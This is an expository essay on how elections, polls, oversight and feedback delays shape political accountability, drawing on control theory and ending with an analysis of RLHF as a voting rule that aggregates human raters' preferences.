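These lotteries are evidence against the idea that voters gain control by voting more often, at least when two-year terms are compared with terms of four or six years. They don't show that longer terms are always better, since no lottery has tested terms as long as twenty years. They also don't measure how term length affects selection over time. A four-year term may make a senator work harder, but voters who chose badly have to wait twice as long to replace her as they would under a two-year term. Attendance and bill counts also measure activity rather than quality, so a senator who introduces ten pointless bills scores higher than one who spends the year improving a single good one.

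## Field experiments that gave voters or legislators better information

Brazil's published audits made corrupt mayors less likely to win re-election, especially where a local radio station could spread the news. Many charities and aid donors hope that telling voters directly how their representatives have performed will have a similar effect. Researchers can test this by giving the information to a randomly chosen group of voters and comparing their votes with those of voters who didn't receive it.

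### The Metaketa trials

Early experiments of this kind had mixed results, and they were hard to interpret because studies that find an effect are more likely to get published. EGAP, a research network, therefore organised Metaketa I, a set of trials whose teams agreed on their methods beforehand and promised to publish whatever they found. Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019), in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, report the combined results. A planned trial in India fell through, which left six in five countries:

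| Trial | What voters learned about |
|---|---|
| Benin | Their representative's work in the national legislature |
| Brazil | Irregularities in municipal spending |
| Burkina Faso | The quality of municipal services |
| Mexico | Misuse of municipal funds |
| Uganda, first trial | Candidates' policy positions and experience |
| Uganda, second trial | Irregularities in local budgets |

Each team informed voters privately in the two months before an election, by leaflet, text message or video. The messages compared the incumbent with other politicians so that voters could tell whether the incumbent's figures were good or bad.

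Whether a message is good news also depends on what the voter expected. In Benin, researchers first asked people whether their representative took part in legislative sessions more or less than others did. Learning that the answer was "a little more" was bad news for someone who had said "much more" and good news for someone who had said "much less". Voters had much to learn, since across the trials their expectations were almost unrelated to how politicians had actually performed (a correlation of 0.05).

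The combined analysis covers 24,007 observations from post-election surveys. Good news raised support for the incumbent by 0.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −2.0 to 3.2), and bad news raised it by 0.4 points (−2.8 to 3.5). Both estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the information had no clear overall effect on turnout either. Dunning and colleagues then tried 18,886 combinations of analysis choices, and fewer than 1 percent produced a statistically significant effect on votes.

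The trials had a good chance of detecting a change in about five votes out of every hundred, but smaller effects can decide elections. A mayor who expects half the vote, with a standard deviation of 7 points, has a 50 percent chance of re-election. Losing 2.8 points, the largest loss inside the interval for bad news, would cut that chance to 34 percent. The trials are therefore strong evidence against a large response to this kind of campaign, but they don't rule out a smaller one that would worry a mayor in a close race.

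### Why the news changed so few votes

On average, the information did not change what voters thought of a politician's honesty or effort, which would help explain why it did not change their votes. In some trials, many people had trouble understanding the message. Distrust does not seem to be the explanation, since Dunning and colleagues found no larger effect among voters who considered the source credible. They also found that the effect did not differ between voters who shared the incumbent's party or ethnic group and voters who did not. Some politicians seem to have tried to undermine bad news, but the effects were just as weak where none did.

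A report of wrongdoing can even help an incumbent. Residents who assume their mayor misspends 30 percent of the budget should think better of her if an audit finds 15 percent. EGAP's *The Effect of Incumbent Malfeasance Revelations* describes something similar in the Mexican trial, where voters already had a low and fairly accurate opinion of the parties in office. The information raised the incumbent party's vote by 3 percentage points. In official returns, the gain was smaller where the reported misuse was worse, so voters took some notice of the leaflets' content. EGAP adds that unsurprising reports reduced turnout, while reports of very high or very low misuse increased it.

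Boas, Hidalgo and Toral found in *Accountability Backlash* that signs of good municipal schools in Brazil reduced support for the local incumbent. Only the people with the most reason to care about schools responded as expected. Perhaps the others wanted the money spent on something else. Voters can't learn from a leaflet about one policy how to weigh it against the incumbent's other policies.

### Corruption in surveys and in elections

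People react much more strongly to corruption in hypothetical elections than in real ones. In a typical survey experiment, they read about an invented politician and say whether they would vote for him, and only some of the descriptions mention bribes. *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti 2020) combined many experiments and found that information about corruption lowered politicians' vote share by about 32 percentage points in survey experiments and zero in field experiments.

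Survey answers probably exaggerate the penalty for corruption. Few people like to admit they would support a corrupt politician, and they give up nothing by rejecting an invented one. A real voter may have to give up a party she agrees with or a mayor who repaired the pumps. Some surveys include such trade-offs by asking people to choose between invented candidates who differ in several ways. Incerti suggests using these surveys to compare realistic candidates as a whole, instead of isolating the average effect of corruption. For example, researchers could measure how often voters prefer a corrupt candidate from their own party to an honest opponent.

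Field experiments may instead understate the effect of information, because many people never read the leaflet. If one household in five reads it and one reader in ten turns against the mayor, she loses only 2 percentage points among the people meant to receive it, which is too small a loss for most trials to detect. A scandal that fills the news for months could do far more damage than a leaflet, though probably less than the surveys imply.

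### Reaching most of the electorate

In the Metaketa trials, most voters who learned something had little reason to think their neighbours had learned it too. In *Mass Political Information on Social Media*, Enríquez, Larreguy and colleagues tested whether a campaign's effect depends on how many people it reaches. In the week before Mexico's 2018 municipal elections, a non-partisan organisation ran 26-second Facebook advertisements about irregularities that federal auditors had found in municipal spending. The researchers randomly assigned 128 municipalities to have the advertisements aimed at none, 20 percent or 80 percent of the electorate. They also randomly chose which areas to target within each municipality.

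Half of the mayors had few irregularities or none, and their parties gained votes:

| Share of the electorate targeted | Gain in targeted areas | Gain elsewhere in the municipality |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 to 3 points | Negligible |
| 80% | 7 to 8 points | Almost as large as in targeted areas |

The parties of mayors with worse records did not lose a statistically significant share of the vote. Enríquez and colleagues suggest that voters may already have known about the problems, or that many had already decided to vote for MORENA, a new party that won elections across the country that year.

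Only about 15 percent of adults in targeted areas watched at least three seconds of the video. For these viewers alone to produce the average gain of 6 to 7 points, about 40 percent or more of them would have had to switch to the incumbent's party. It is more plausible that viewers also influenced other voters by talking to them, and the gains were larger in municipalities where residents were more likely to be Facebook friends. The effect is still surprisingly large for such a short video. Enríquez and colleagues mention a later Facebook campaign in Colombia that also changed votes, but its advertisements explained how to report electoral malpractice, so it did not replicate this experiment.

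A campaign that everyone knows about may also help voters act together. Maloy (2015), in *Intermediate Conditions of Democratic Accountability*, treats such coordination as a separate requirement from good information, because politicians can exploit divisions among voters who judge them by different standards. Three of the Metaketa teams also informed voters in public. In those trials, good news had a large effect on votes, but one trial accounted for most of it.

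*Publicizing Malfeasance* (Larreguy, Marshall and Snyder, 2020) used the timing of Mexican audit releases to study how local media affect voters' response to the audits. Each additional local station increased the electoral penalty for serious misuse of funds, or the reward for a clean audit, by up to one percentage point. A review by the International Growth Centre (IGC) also finds weak effects when voters receive information privately and larger ones when the media spread it.

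Even a campaign that reaches everyone cannot show how politicians would behave if they expected one before every election. The Metaketa messages arrived after the incumbents had done most of their work. A mayor who knew four years ahead that every household would see her audit would have more reason not to misuse public money. The audits might then find little, and publishing them might change hardly any votes, even though the threat of publication was deterring misuse. But she could also neglect whatever the audit did not cover, or spend the last month of the campaign attacking the auditors. IGC warns that politicians' strategic reactions can cancel out the effect of information.

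### How the quality of officials affects what voters learn

Slough argues that accurate information may also fail to change votes because good and bad politicians may be doing the same thing. In her model, a mayor either spends the budget on a public project or keeps it. Competent mayors are better at making officials work, so their projects succeed more often. The value of a successful project depends on how capable the officials are.

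Suppose that projects succeed 80 percent of the time under competent mayors and 40 percent under incompetent ones, and that half of all mayors are competent. Let *q* be the value of a successful project for each euro spent. Mayors in the model value a euro of public benefit as much as a euro in their own pockets, so a mayor in her last term funds the project if

chance of success × *q* ≥ 1.

Competent mayors therefore fund projects when *q* is at least 1.25, and incompetent mayors do so when *q* is at least 2.5. The table shows the probability voters should assign to a first-term mayor being competent, depending on whether they see the project or an audit of the money.

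| Quality of officials | Who funds projects | If voters see the project | If voters see the spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (*q* = 1) | Nobody | 50%, since there is never a project | 50%, since every mayor keeps the money |
| Medium (*q* = 1.5) | Competent mayors | 100% after success, 17% otherwise | 100% if she funded it, 0% if she did not |
| High (*q* = 3) | Everybody | 67% after success, 25% otherwise | 50%, since every mayor funds it |

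An audit is very useful in the middle row and useless in the other two. When officials are highly capable, voters do better by looking at the embankment than at the accounts. When *q* is a little below 2.5, incompetent mayors fund projects in their first term to win re-election and keep the money in their second.

Slough tested the model by revisiting earlier studies of Brazilian mayors, using the average education of municipal employees to measure the quality of officials. Mayors became more corrupt in their second term only in towns with less educated staff. In towns with better-educated staff, voters did not think more highly of a mayor after hearing that she was clean, which makes sense if they already expected it. Slough adjusted for population, income and residents' education, among other things, but educated officials were not assigned to towns at random, so some other difference between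 the towns could still explain the pattern.

The model also fits the Metaketa results less well than the Brazilian results. In the model, an audit is useless when voters can already predict what any mayor will do, but the Metaketa voters' expectations were barely related to what their politicians had done.

### What politicians believe about their voters

Politicians can also misread voters. A mayor learns little from votes about what people think of each policy, and so has to rely on letters, meetings and the occasional poll. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) collected 3,765 surveys from American state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014. They asked these politicians what percentage of people in their district would agree with various policies, then compared the answers with estimates from large opinion surveys.

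Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their districts were. In the average district, about 57 percent of people supported same-sex marriage, but politicians guessed 50 percent. On background checks for gun buyers, they put opposition about 36 points too high. Republicans made the larger errors. Where the public was evenly split on same-sex marriage, the average Republican politician believed people opposed it by nearly three to one.

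Bad polling is unlikely to explain this. When both candidates in a district answered, the Republican tended to see a more conservative public than the Democrat did, and they could not both be right. Politicians in closely contested districts made similar errors, so competition did not seem to help. Politicians' guesses varied with actual opinion across districts, but they were consistently too conservative.

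Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians pay too much attention to the people who contact them. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39 percent more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the US House, and they were especially likely to contact fellow Republicans. The conservative slant may not be universal, though. The political scientist Alexander Furnas, interviewed by the Niskanen Center, found that unelected officials, lobbyists and journalists overestimate how much the public agrees with them, but he found less support for a general conservative bias.

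These errors weaken Matsusaka's argument that legislators are unlikely to be mistaken when opinion is very one-sided. Broockman and Skovron estimate that more than 70 percent of people in every district supported background checks, but most politicians thought their voters were about evenly divided or opposed.

### Giving legislators poll results

If legislators vote against local opinion because they misjudge it, a poll might change how they vote. Butler and Nickerson, in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote*, tested this in New Mexico during a special summer session in 2008 on the governor's spending proposals. They surveyed 10,690 residents and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion. The experiment measured agreement with voters,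 not the quality of the proposals, so it cannot show whether the polls helped legislators make better decisions or encouraged them to pander.

Legislators who received the results might have told their colleagues, which would make the experiment understate the effect. Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, estimated that the total effect was twice as large as first reported. Coppock (2016) then found an error in his code and concluded that there was too little evidence that the information had spread.

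A larger attempt was much less successful. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 state legislators to use a website with estimates of opinion in their districts. Only 11 percent opened it in the first of two experiments and 2.3 percent in the second. Those who looked at the data judged their constituents' opinions no more accurately. In the first experiment, legislators who had seen their own district's figures were wrong by about 18 percentage points on average, the same as those who had seen none. However, only about a fifth of the legislators who opened the site answered the follow-up survey, so the experiment could not rule out that the figures had reduced errors by as much as a third.

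The two experiments also differed in timing and subject. Legislators in New Mexico received a few figures about a decision they were about to make, on a subject where many had probably not yet taken a public position. Kalla and Porter offered data on familiar disputes such as abortion and gun sales, with no particular vote approaching. A poll may be more useful to a legislator who has yet to make up her mind. The Niskanen Center also reports work by Adam Thal, who found that politicians overestimate how many of their constituents struggle financially, and that correcting them does not change their opinions. In *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators’ support for undemocratic practices*, however, Druckman, Kang and colleagues changed legislators' attitudes by correcting their beliefs about the other party's supporters.

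## What slow feedback can control, and how democracies make up for it

A poll can show a legislator within days what her voters want, but the voters can replace her only on election day. The wait matters more when a mistake gets worse over time. A bus stop that the mayor puts on the wrong street is the same small nuisance four years later, but a leak in an embankment widens and may destroy it by then.

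### Government as steering

In *The Nerves of Government* (1963), the political scientist Karl Deutsch proposed treating government less as a problem of power and more as one of steering. The word "government" comes from a Greek word for the work of a ship's steersman, who compares the ship's position with its course, turns the wheel, and then checks the result. According to *Cibernetica e ordine sociale* (Carradore, 2013), Deutsch also compared governing to driving on an icy road. A driver who expects a skid can control it with small movements of the wheel, but one who reacts slowly or turns too hard will make it worse.

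Powell (1985), in *An Analysis of Congressional Process*, quotes Deutsch's account of four quantities that affect whether steering succeeds. Suppose a river is rising and a town's crews are stacking barriers along the bank. The load is how far and how fast the river rises. The lag is the time between a reading of the river gauge and the crews' response to it. If the river rises 5 centimetres an hour and the lag is six hours, a barrier built to match the reading will be 30 centimetres too low when it is finished. The lead is how far ahead the town can predict correctly. With a reliable six-hour forecast, the crews could add the missing 30 centimetres. American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* defines the fourth quantity, gain, as the amount of correction for an error of a given size.

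More load or lag makes success less likely, and more lead makes it more likely. More gain helps only up to a point, because a strong response to old information can overshoot. Suppose the town's pump budget becomes €100,000 too small. Each year the council starts from last year's budget and adjusts it by the gap shown in the latest accounts, which cover the year before last.

| Year | Council corrects the whole gap | Council corrects a quarter of it |
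|---|---|---|
| 1 | €100,000 too little | €100,000 too little |
| 2 | €100,000 too little | €100,000 too little |
| 3 | Right | €75,000 too little |
| 4 | €100,000 too much | €50,000 too little |
| 5 | €100,000 too much | €31,000 too little |
| 6 | Right | €19,000 too little |
| 7 | €100,000 too little | €11,000 too little |

The council that corrects the whole gap keeps swinging between too little and too much, because it makes up for the same shortfall twice. The cautious council has nearly solved the problem by year 7. Keeping track of recent increases would also stop the swings, but a newly elected council may not know about the increases its predecessor just made.

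Deutsch wanted researchers to ask how long governments take to notice a new problem and decide what to do about it, and how much of the delay comes from consulting more people.

### Criticism that comes too late

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), worried about machines that work faster than the people in charge of them. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argues that human criticism of a machine "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant", because understanding the machine may take longer than the machine needs to finish its task, even if people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. A driver can hit a wall before she has time to react to seeing it. The owner of an automatic bottle factory set to maximum output may go bankrupt, with a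 huge stock of unsellable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

The factory owner could have switched off the machines at any time, but he didn't know he should. Wiener compares this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand up because the nerves do not carry signals about the body's position. Similarly, residents of a town with a neglected pump can dismiss the mayor, but they may see no reason to until the town floods.

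Wiener expected trouble wherever two controllers work together at very different speeds, which would include voters and their governments, and people who review the actions of AI agents. He knew of draughts programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning. He advised that if we cannot interfere with a machine once we have started it, we should be sure its purpose is the one we really want. Mansbridge gives similar advice to voters whose representatives are hard to monitor.

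### How many bits it takes to control a growing error

Control theorists later worked out how much information a controller needs. Suppose that an error multiplies by *a* at each step, that outside disturbances add to it, and that a controller subtracts a correction:

next error = *a* × error + disturbance − correction.

The controller cannot see the error and relies on messages from an observer who can. In the early 2000s Girish Nair and Robin Evans, and separately Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, proved versions of the data-rate theorem. Under this theorem, the controller can keep the error within bounds only if it receives, on average, more than log₂ *a* bits per step.

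To see why, suppose the controller can only place the error within a range 4 units wide. One step later, that range is 4*a* units wide. A correction moves the range without narrowing it, but a one-bit message can cut it in half. If *a* is above 2, the range grows faster than the messages can shrink it, so the uncertainty about the error increases without limit.

Sahai and Mitter's *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* gives an example in which the error is multiplied by *a* = 1.5 at each step and then shifted by a disturbance of at most 0.5 in either direction. The observer reports only whether the error is above zero. Suppose the error starts between −2 and 2 and the observer reports that it is above zero, so it is between 0 and 2. Growth and the disturbance leave it between −0.5 and 3.5, and the controller subtracts 1.5 to bring it back to between −2 and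 2. If the error is below zero, the controller adds 1.5 instead. One bit per step is therefore enough to keep the error between −2 and 2 forever.

Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) prove in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that one bit per step is enough whenever *a* is below 2, even if disturbances are occasionally very large. In their method, the observer mostly reports whether the error is above or below zero. At scheduled times, it instead uses the bit to report whether the error is still within its expected limits. If it isn't, the controller stops making corrections and searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the error again.

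Control becomes looser as *a* approaches 2. With disturbances of up to 0.5, one bit per step can at best guarantee that the error stays within 0.5/(1 − *a*/2) of zero. That limit is 2 when *a* is 1.5, 10 when *a* is 1.9 and 100 when *a* is 1.99.

### One verdict every 48 months

The following calculation illustrates the theorem and is not an estimate for any real government. Suppose a government's only information is the voters' verdict, keep or dismiss, every four years. With one bit per term, the government can control only errors that take more than four years to double, which means they grow by less than about 19 percent a year.

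| Time the error takes to double | Growth over one term | The government needs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.3 times | 0.4 bits per term |
| 4 years | 2 times | 1 bit |
| 1 year | 16 times | 4 bits |
| 1 month | 280 trillion times | 48 bits |

If several errors grow independently, the bits of feedback needed to control each one add up. One bit per term could control a single problem that grows by 10 percent a year, but 20 such problems would together need about 11 bits per term. Bundling therefore matters here too, because voters give only one verdict on all 20.

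Noise reduces what the verdict can control. In the earlier example of selection, where noise was as large as the difference between good and bad mayors, voters misjudged 31 percent of mayors. A yes-or-no message that is wrong that often carries at most about 0.11 bits. Such verdicts could control only errors that take more than about 37 years to double. Sahai and Mitter show that even this figure can be too optimistic. The usual measure of a noisy channel's capacity applies when the receiver can wait for a long run of messages and then sort out the mistakes, but a growing error gets worse during the wait.

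Real politics breaks most of the theorem's assumptions, and some of the differences make control easier. A mayor can look at the river herself, and the vote count shows her margin as well as whether she won. Many mistakes, like the misplaced bus stop, do not grow.

Elections differ from the theorem's setting in other ways that make control harder. The theorem assumes an observer who can measure the error and has agreed with the controller on what each message means. Voters rarely see the error, and the next mayor can't learn from a dismissal whether to spend more or less on pumps. The theorem also assumes a controller who wants to remove the error and can make corrections of any size, but some mayors don't want to remove it, and some harms, such as drownings, can't be reversed. The illustration therefore supports only the modest conclusion that governments need other sources of information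 to control problems that grow quickly.

### Opinion as a thermostat

Polls are one such source. In 1995 the political scientist Christopher Wlezien proposed that public opinion works like a thermostat:

demand for more = level people want − level they have.

If residents want the town to spend €50 a head on flood defences and it spends €40, they will ask for more, and if the mayor then raises spending to €55, they will ask for less. Surveys measure this by asking, for instance, whether the government spends too little, too much or about the right amount on defence. Unlike a vote for a candidate, the answers show which way to correct a policy, and pollsters can collect them for each policy at any time.

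Researchers have found this pattern in several countries, and opinion moves similarly across income and education levels. But the pattern doesn't appear in every policy area, and most people follow policy only in a general way. The level of demand that polls show can also be misleading. Large majorities of Americans want less spending on "welfare" and more on "the poor", and most such questions don't mention who would pay. Changes over time in the answers to the same question are probably a better guide than the answers at any one time.

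Stuart Soroka and Wlezien also find that policy tends to move after opinion does, and they find little sign that opinion moves towards changes politicians are still planning. This makes it less likely that policy and opinion match only because politicians have persuaded the public.

Politicians have reason to read polls because another election is coming. Mansbridge uses the term "anticipatory representation" for their attempts to please the voters they expect to face next time. Polls help them learn what those voters want, so one vote every four years can influence hundreds of decisions in between. This works less well if politicians misread their voters, as Broockman and Skovron found many do, and it encourages pandering when voters are mistaken.

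### Patrols, alarms and rules set in advance

Representatives also have to control the officials who carry out their decisions. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguish between "police patrols", in which legislators routinely inspect agencies, and "fire alarms", in which they wait for citizens or interest groups to complain. They argue that fire alarms are more efficient for Congress, so a legislature that carries out few inspections is not necessarily neglecting its job.

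Suppose the town has 100 pumps and an inspector who tests five a week. Each pump gets a test every 20 weeks, so a broken one goes unnoticed for about 10 weeks on average. A complaints line could cut this to a day for a pump that residents can hear grinding. But if a pump is silent and runs only during floods, nobody will complain about it until there is a flood. Relying on complaints also favours people organised enough to make them, such as the clothing workers in CORE Econ's tariff example. Routine inspections are slower, but like the scheduled checks in Kostina and colleagues' method, they can find trouble that nobody has reported.

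Legislators may do too little of either kind of oversight, because they all benefit from it but each would prefer a colleague to do the work. But Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, finds that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that this oversight significantly affects agencies, even though Congress is poorly designed for it.

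Rules set in advance can help when feedback would come too late. A law might forbid the mayor to spend the repair fund on anything but repairs, or require her to give three weeks' notice before selling public land. Such rules limit the damage she can do before anyone notices. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that these rules reduce legislators' need to intervene but do not remove it, because somebody still has to act on complaints.

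Courts let a single resident start the correction. A judge can halt construction on the flood plain within days, whatever the majority thinks. In Maskin and Tirole's model, such unelected decision-makers are preferable when a minority is likely to suffer serious harm. But the threat of lawsuits can also make government less responsive. Niskanen Center's *When politics dams feedback* cites the government reformer Jennifer Pahlka's point that fear of litigation often leads to regulations that protect officials from reprisals and cut them off from feedback of all kinds.

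In some American states, voters who collect enough signatures can force a recall, which is a vote on whether to remove an official before the term ends. Californians removed Governor Gray Davis this way in 2003, less than a year after re-electing him, and voted to keep Governor Gavin Newsom in 2021. A recall lets voters act before the next regular election, but the vote is still only a yes-or-no judgment of one person.

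### Cyberfolk

*Momentum and control* argues that democracies still depend on nineteenth-century ideas and that lags and distortions easily overwhelm them. The paper draws on the work of Stafford Beer, a British cybernetician who proposed a much faster form of public feedback in the early 1970s, while he was in Chile working on Cybersyn, an experimental system to manage the economy in close to real time. For a related project, Cyberfolk, he built a device with a dial that citizens could turn to show how they felt, from extreme unhappiness to complete bliss, as they watched a live television broadcast at home about a proposed policy. The system would add up the signals electrically and show the government the total at once. Beer expected this to improve people's well-being and keep the public and the government in balance, but Chile never put the system into general use.

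If the government could distinguish 100 levels of happiness and read the total once a minute, an hour's broadcast would provide up to about 400 bits, compared with one bit from a two-candidate election. But those bits would measure how viewers felt about the broadcast, which might have little to do with whether the policy would work. Under the data-rate theorem, only information about the error that the controller is trying to correct counts.

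Beer's critics worried mostly about surveillance, although a total of many signals does not identify anyone. A more serious problem is that the speaker and the dials influence each other. A minister who watches the total will learn which phrases raise it. She and her audience could please or anger each other for years without either learning anything about the pumps.

### What slowness protects against

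A government that reacts to every signal will also react to noise. American Scientist describes a car's speed control that cannot hold 60 up a hill and makes up for it by going 80 down the other side. Frightened voters can likewise push politicians into passing laws they later regret, such as California's loyalty oath of 1950. Powell cites the physicist John Platt, who thought the framers of the US Constitution deliberately designed a system of "stabilization feedbacks" with different response times for different purposes. Members of the House face election every two years, presidents every four and senators every six, while federal judges serve for life.

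Long gaps between elections make governments elected during a panic rarer but longer-lasting, so they offer only limited protection from passing moods. Suppose the public panics for three months in every four years. A town that followed every mood would spend those three months under panic policies. A town that votes every four years on a fixed date has only a 1 in 16 chance of voting during the panic, but if it does, it keeps the resulting policies for 48 months, so the average is also three months per term. Infrequent elections still help if changing course is expensive, or if people in a panic would do something they could not undo.

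Staggered terms and repeated votes give better protection against panics. Only about a third of US Senate seats come up for election at once, so voters in a single panic cannot replace most of the senators. Sweden's parliament has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. This gives people time to calm down before the second vote, although another panic could coincide with the election.

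The same safeguards also delay good decisions, which is dangerous when a problem doubles every month. More frequent elections are not an obvious remedy, since legislators assigned shorter terms by lottery did less legislative work. A town can instead let an official act immediately and require a slower body to confirm the decision. For example, a mayor might order a flood evacuation under a law that ends the order after a week unless the council approves it. She can then act before the water arrives, and the council can let the order expire if it was a mistake.

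## Human ratings as votes in the training of AI systems

Voters judge a government once every few years, while AI developers can collect thousands of human judgements a day and adjust a model to fit them. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), still shares some weaknesses with elections because it combines the choices of many people who disagree into a single result.

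### From comparisons to a score

A language model first learns to predict text, which makes it fluent but also liable to reproduce whatever is harmful in that text. RLHF then changes its behaviour in three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person, called a rater, picks the better one. Many raters do this for many prompts.
2. The developer fits a reward model, which gives every possible answer a score that reflects the raters' choices.
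3. The developer trains the AI model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

In the second step, the developer looks for scores *r* that make the following formula match the raters' choices as closely as possible:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = *e*^*r*(A) / (*e*^*r*(A) + *e*^*r*(B)).

If A and B have equal scores, the chance is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent if A's score is 1 higher and to 95 percent if it is 3 higher.

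Like a voter, a rater chooses between bundles of qualities. One answer may be more accurate and the other more polite, and a single choice does not show which quality mattered. But raters compare many different pairs, so a reward model trained on their choices can capture a general preference for politeness, much as researchers can infer voters' preferences from surveys about invented candidates. The larger loss is that a standard reward model doesn't record who made each choice or how strongly they felt about it.

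### A hidden voting rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters disagree, a reward model trained on enough comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of answers ranks the answers by Borda count. This voting rule gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot.

Few developers chose this rule deliberately, and a different one could produce a different AI model. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example in which 23 people rank three options:

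| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under a Borda count, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. An instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses the head-to-head results, in which A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. These majorities form a cycle, so the rule discards the narrowest one, A's win over B, and B wins.

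If these were answers from an AI model, the reward model would score C highest. But if the developer had never asked about A, the reward model would have scored B above C, even though nobody's opinion of B or C had changed. Raters could also change the result by lying. If two of the nine people who like B best claimed to prefer A to C, B would win by 24 points to 23.

Suppose we want a rule for ranking three or more options that works for any set of individual rankings, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options using only people's views of those two. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, from 1951, shows that the only such rule is a dictatorship, which always follows the same person. It is also hard to design a rule under which nobody gains by lying about their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies such rules,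 and its main example follows one person chosen at random.

Conitzer and colleagues conclude that developers should choose their voting rule deliberately, with help from social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine individual preferences. They expect this to make AI systems fairer, more widely accepted, and more accurate on factual questions, because a varied group is less likely to miss something important. They suggest selecting raters the way some governments select citizens' assemblies, so that the group resembles the population. Instead of using RLHF, developers can write a list of principles and have an AI model make the comparisons, though someone must still decide who writes the list.

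### How much the average user can lose

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Some need to hear about the Pell Grant, which the US government gives to students from low-income families, but most users are well off and would rather read about something else. Suppose 80 percent of users are well off and each lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant, while each of the others gains 10. Mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 units per user on average, but the answer without it wins four out of five comparisons, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out.

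Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even an unlimited number of comparisons cannot always reveal which answer has the highest average value. But the reward model ranks the answers correctly if people's disagreements act like random noise that affects every answer similarly.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much welfare can be lost. They measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare people get. They assume that each person gives every answer a value between 0 and 1 and, when choosing between two answers, usually picks the one they value more. A number *β* measures how consistently they do so.

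| *β* | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Limit on RLHF's distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The limits in the third column apply when each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers. Unlike the distortion of ordinary elections, these limits do not grow with the number of options. They are better when people choose less consistently, because a little randomness reveals how strongly people feel. Someone who hardly cares which answer wins will often pick the one they like less, while someone who cares a great deal rarely will.

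Ratings reveal the strength of people's preferences imperfectly. When *β* is 5, a person with a stake of 0.1 picks their preferred answer 62 percent of the time, 12 points more than chance. A person with a stake of 1 picks it 99 percent of the time, 49 points more than chance. Ten times the stake therefore has only about four times the influence. If a fifth of users value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values that answer at 0 and the others at 0.1, every comparison comes out about even. No method can then identify that answer from these comparisons, although the average user values it about two and a half times as much as any other.

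The last column assumes that training can move the AI model any distance from the original. If that distance is limited, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with *β*. This can happen when most comparisons involve an answer that the original model hardly ever gives. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but may inaccurately score the answers the AI model has to choose between. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback avoids this by looking for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method always achieves the guarantee in the third column.

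These are all worst cases, and ordinary losses may be much smaller. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists a reply subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

### Whose judgement the ratings express

Comparing ratings to votes assumes that raters have a right to decide. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that developers rarely explain what role they want raters to play, and distinguishes three possibilities:

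| Role | Whom to choose as raters | If raters disagree with the designers |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | The designers can overrule them |
| Evidence about facts or community standards | Experts on the facts, or a sample of the community | The designers have a reason to change their minds |
| Authority to decide | A random or representative sample of the public | The designers have a reason to comply even if they still disagree |

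Only the last of these resembles an election. Coyne compares such raters to a "mini-legislature", and thinks they have authority only if they represent the public and the company has agreed to be guided by them. Developers have often recruited raters through online labour platforms instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point about welfare, arguing that a model trained on the pooled choices of unrepresentative contractors does not follow society's preferences. In many projects, therefore, the company is the principal, and the raters are more like hired inspectors than voters.

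Coyne recommends splitting ratings into separate questions and treating each one according to the role that suits it. An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows why this might help. They used a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, and tested reward models on prompts designed to trick an AI model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model fitted only to the helpfulness choices preferred the harmful answer 52 percent of the time, one fitted only to the harmlessness choices 4 percent, and one fitted to both 25 percent. However, the model fitted only to the harmlessness choices was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers to ordinary questions.

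The researchers then fitted a model that estimates a range of scores for each answer. The range is wide when raters seem to be applying different standards. Judging answers by the bottom of the range cut the figure to 13 percent, with little loss of accuracy about helpfulness.

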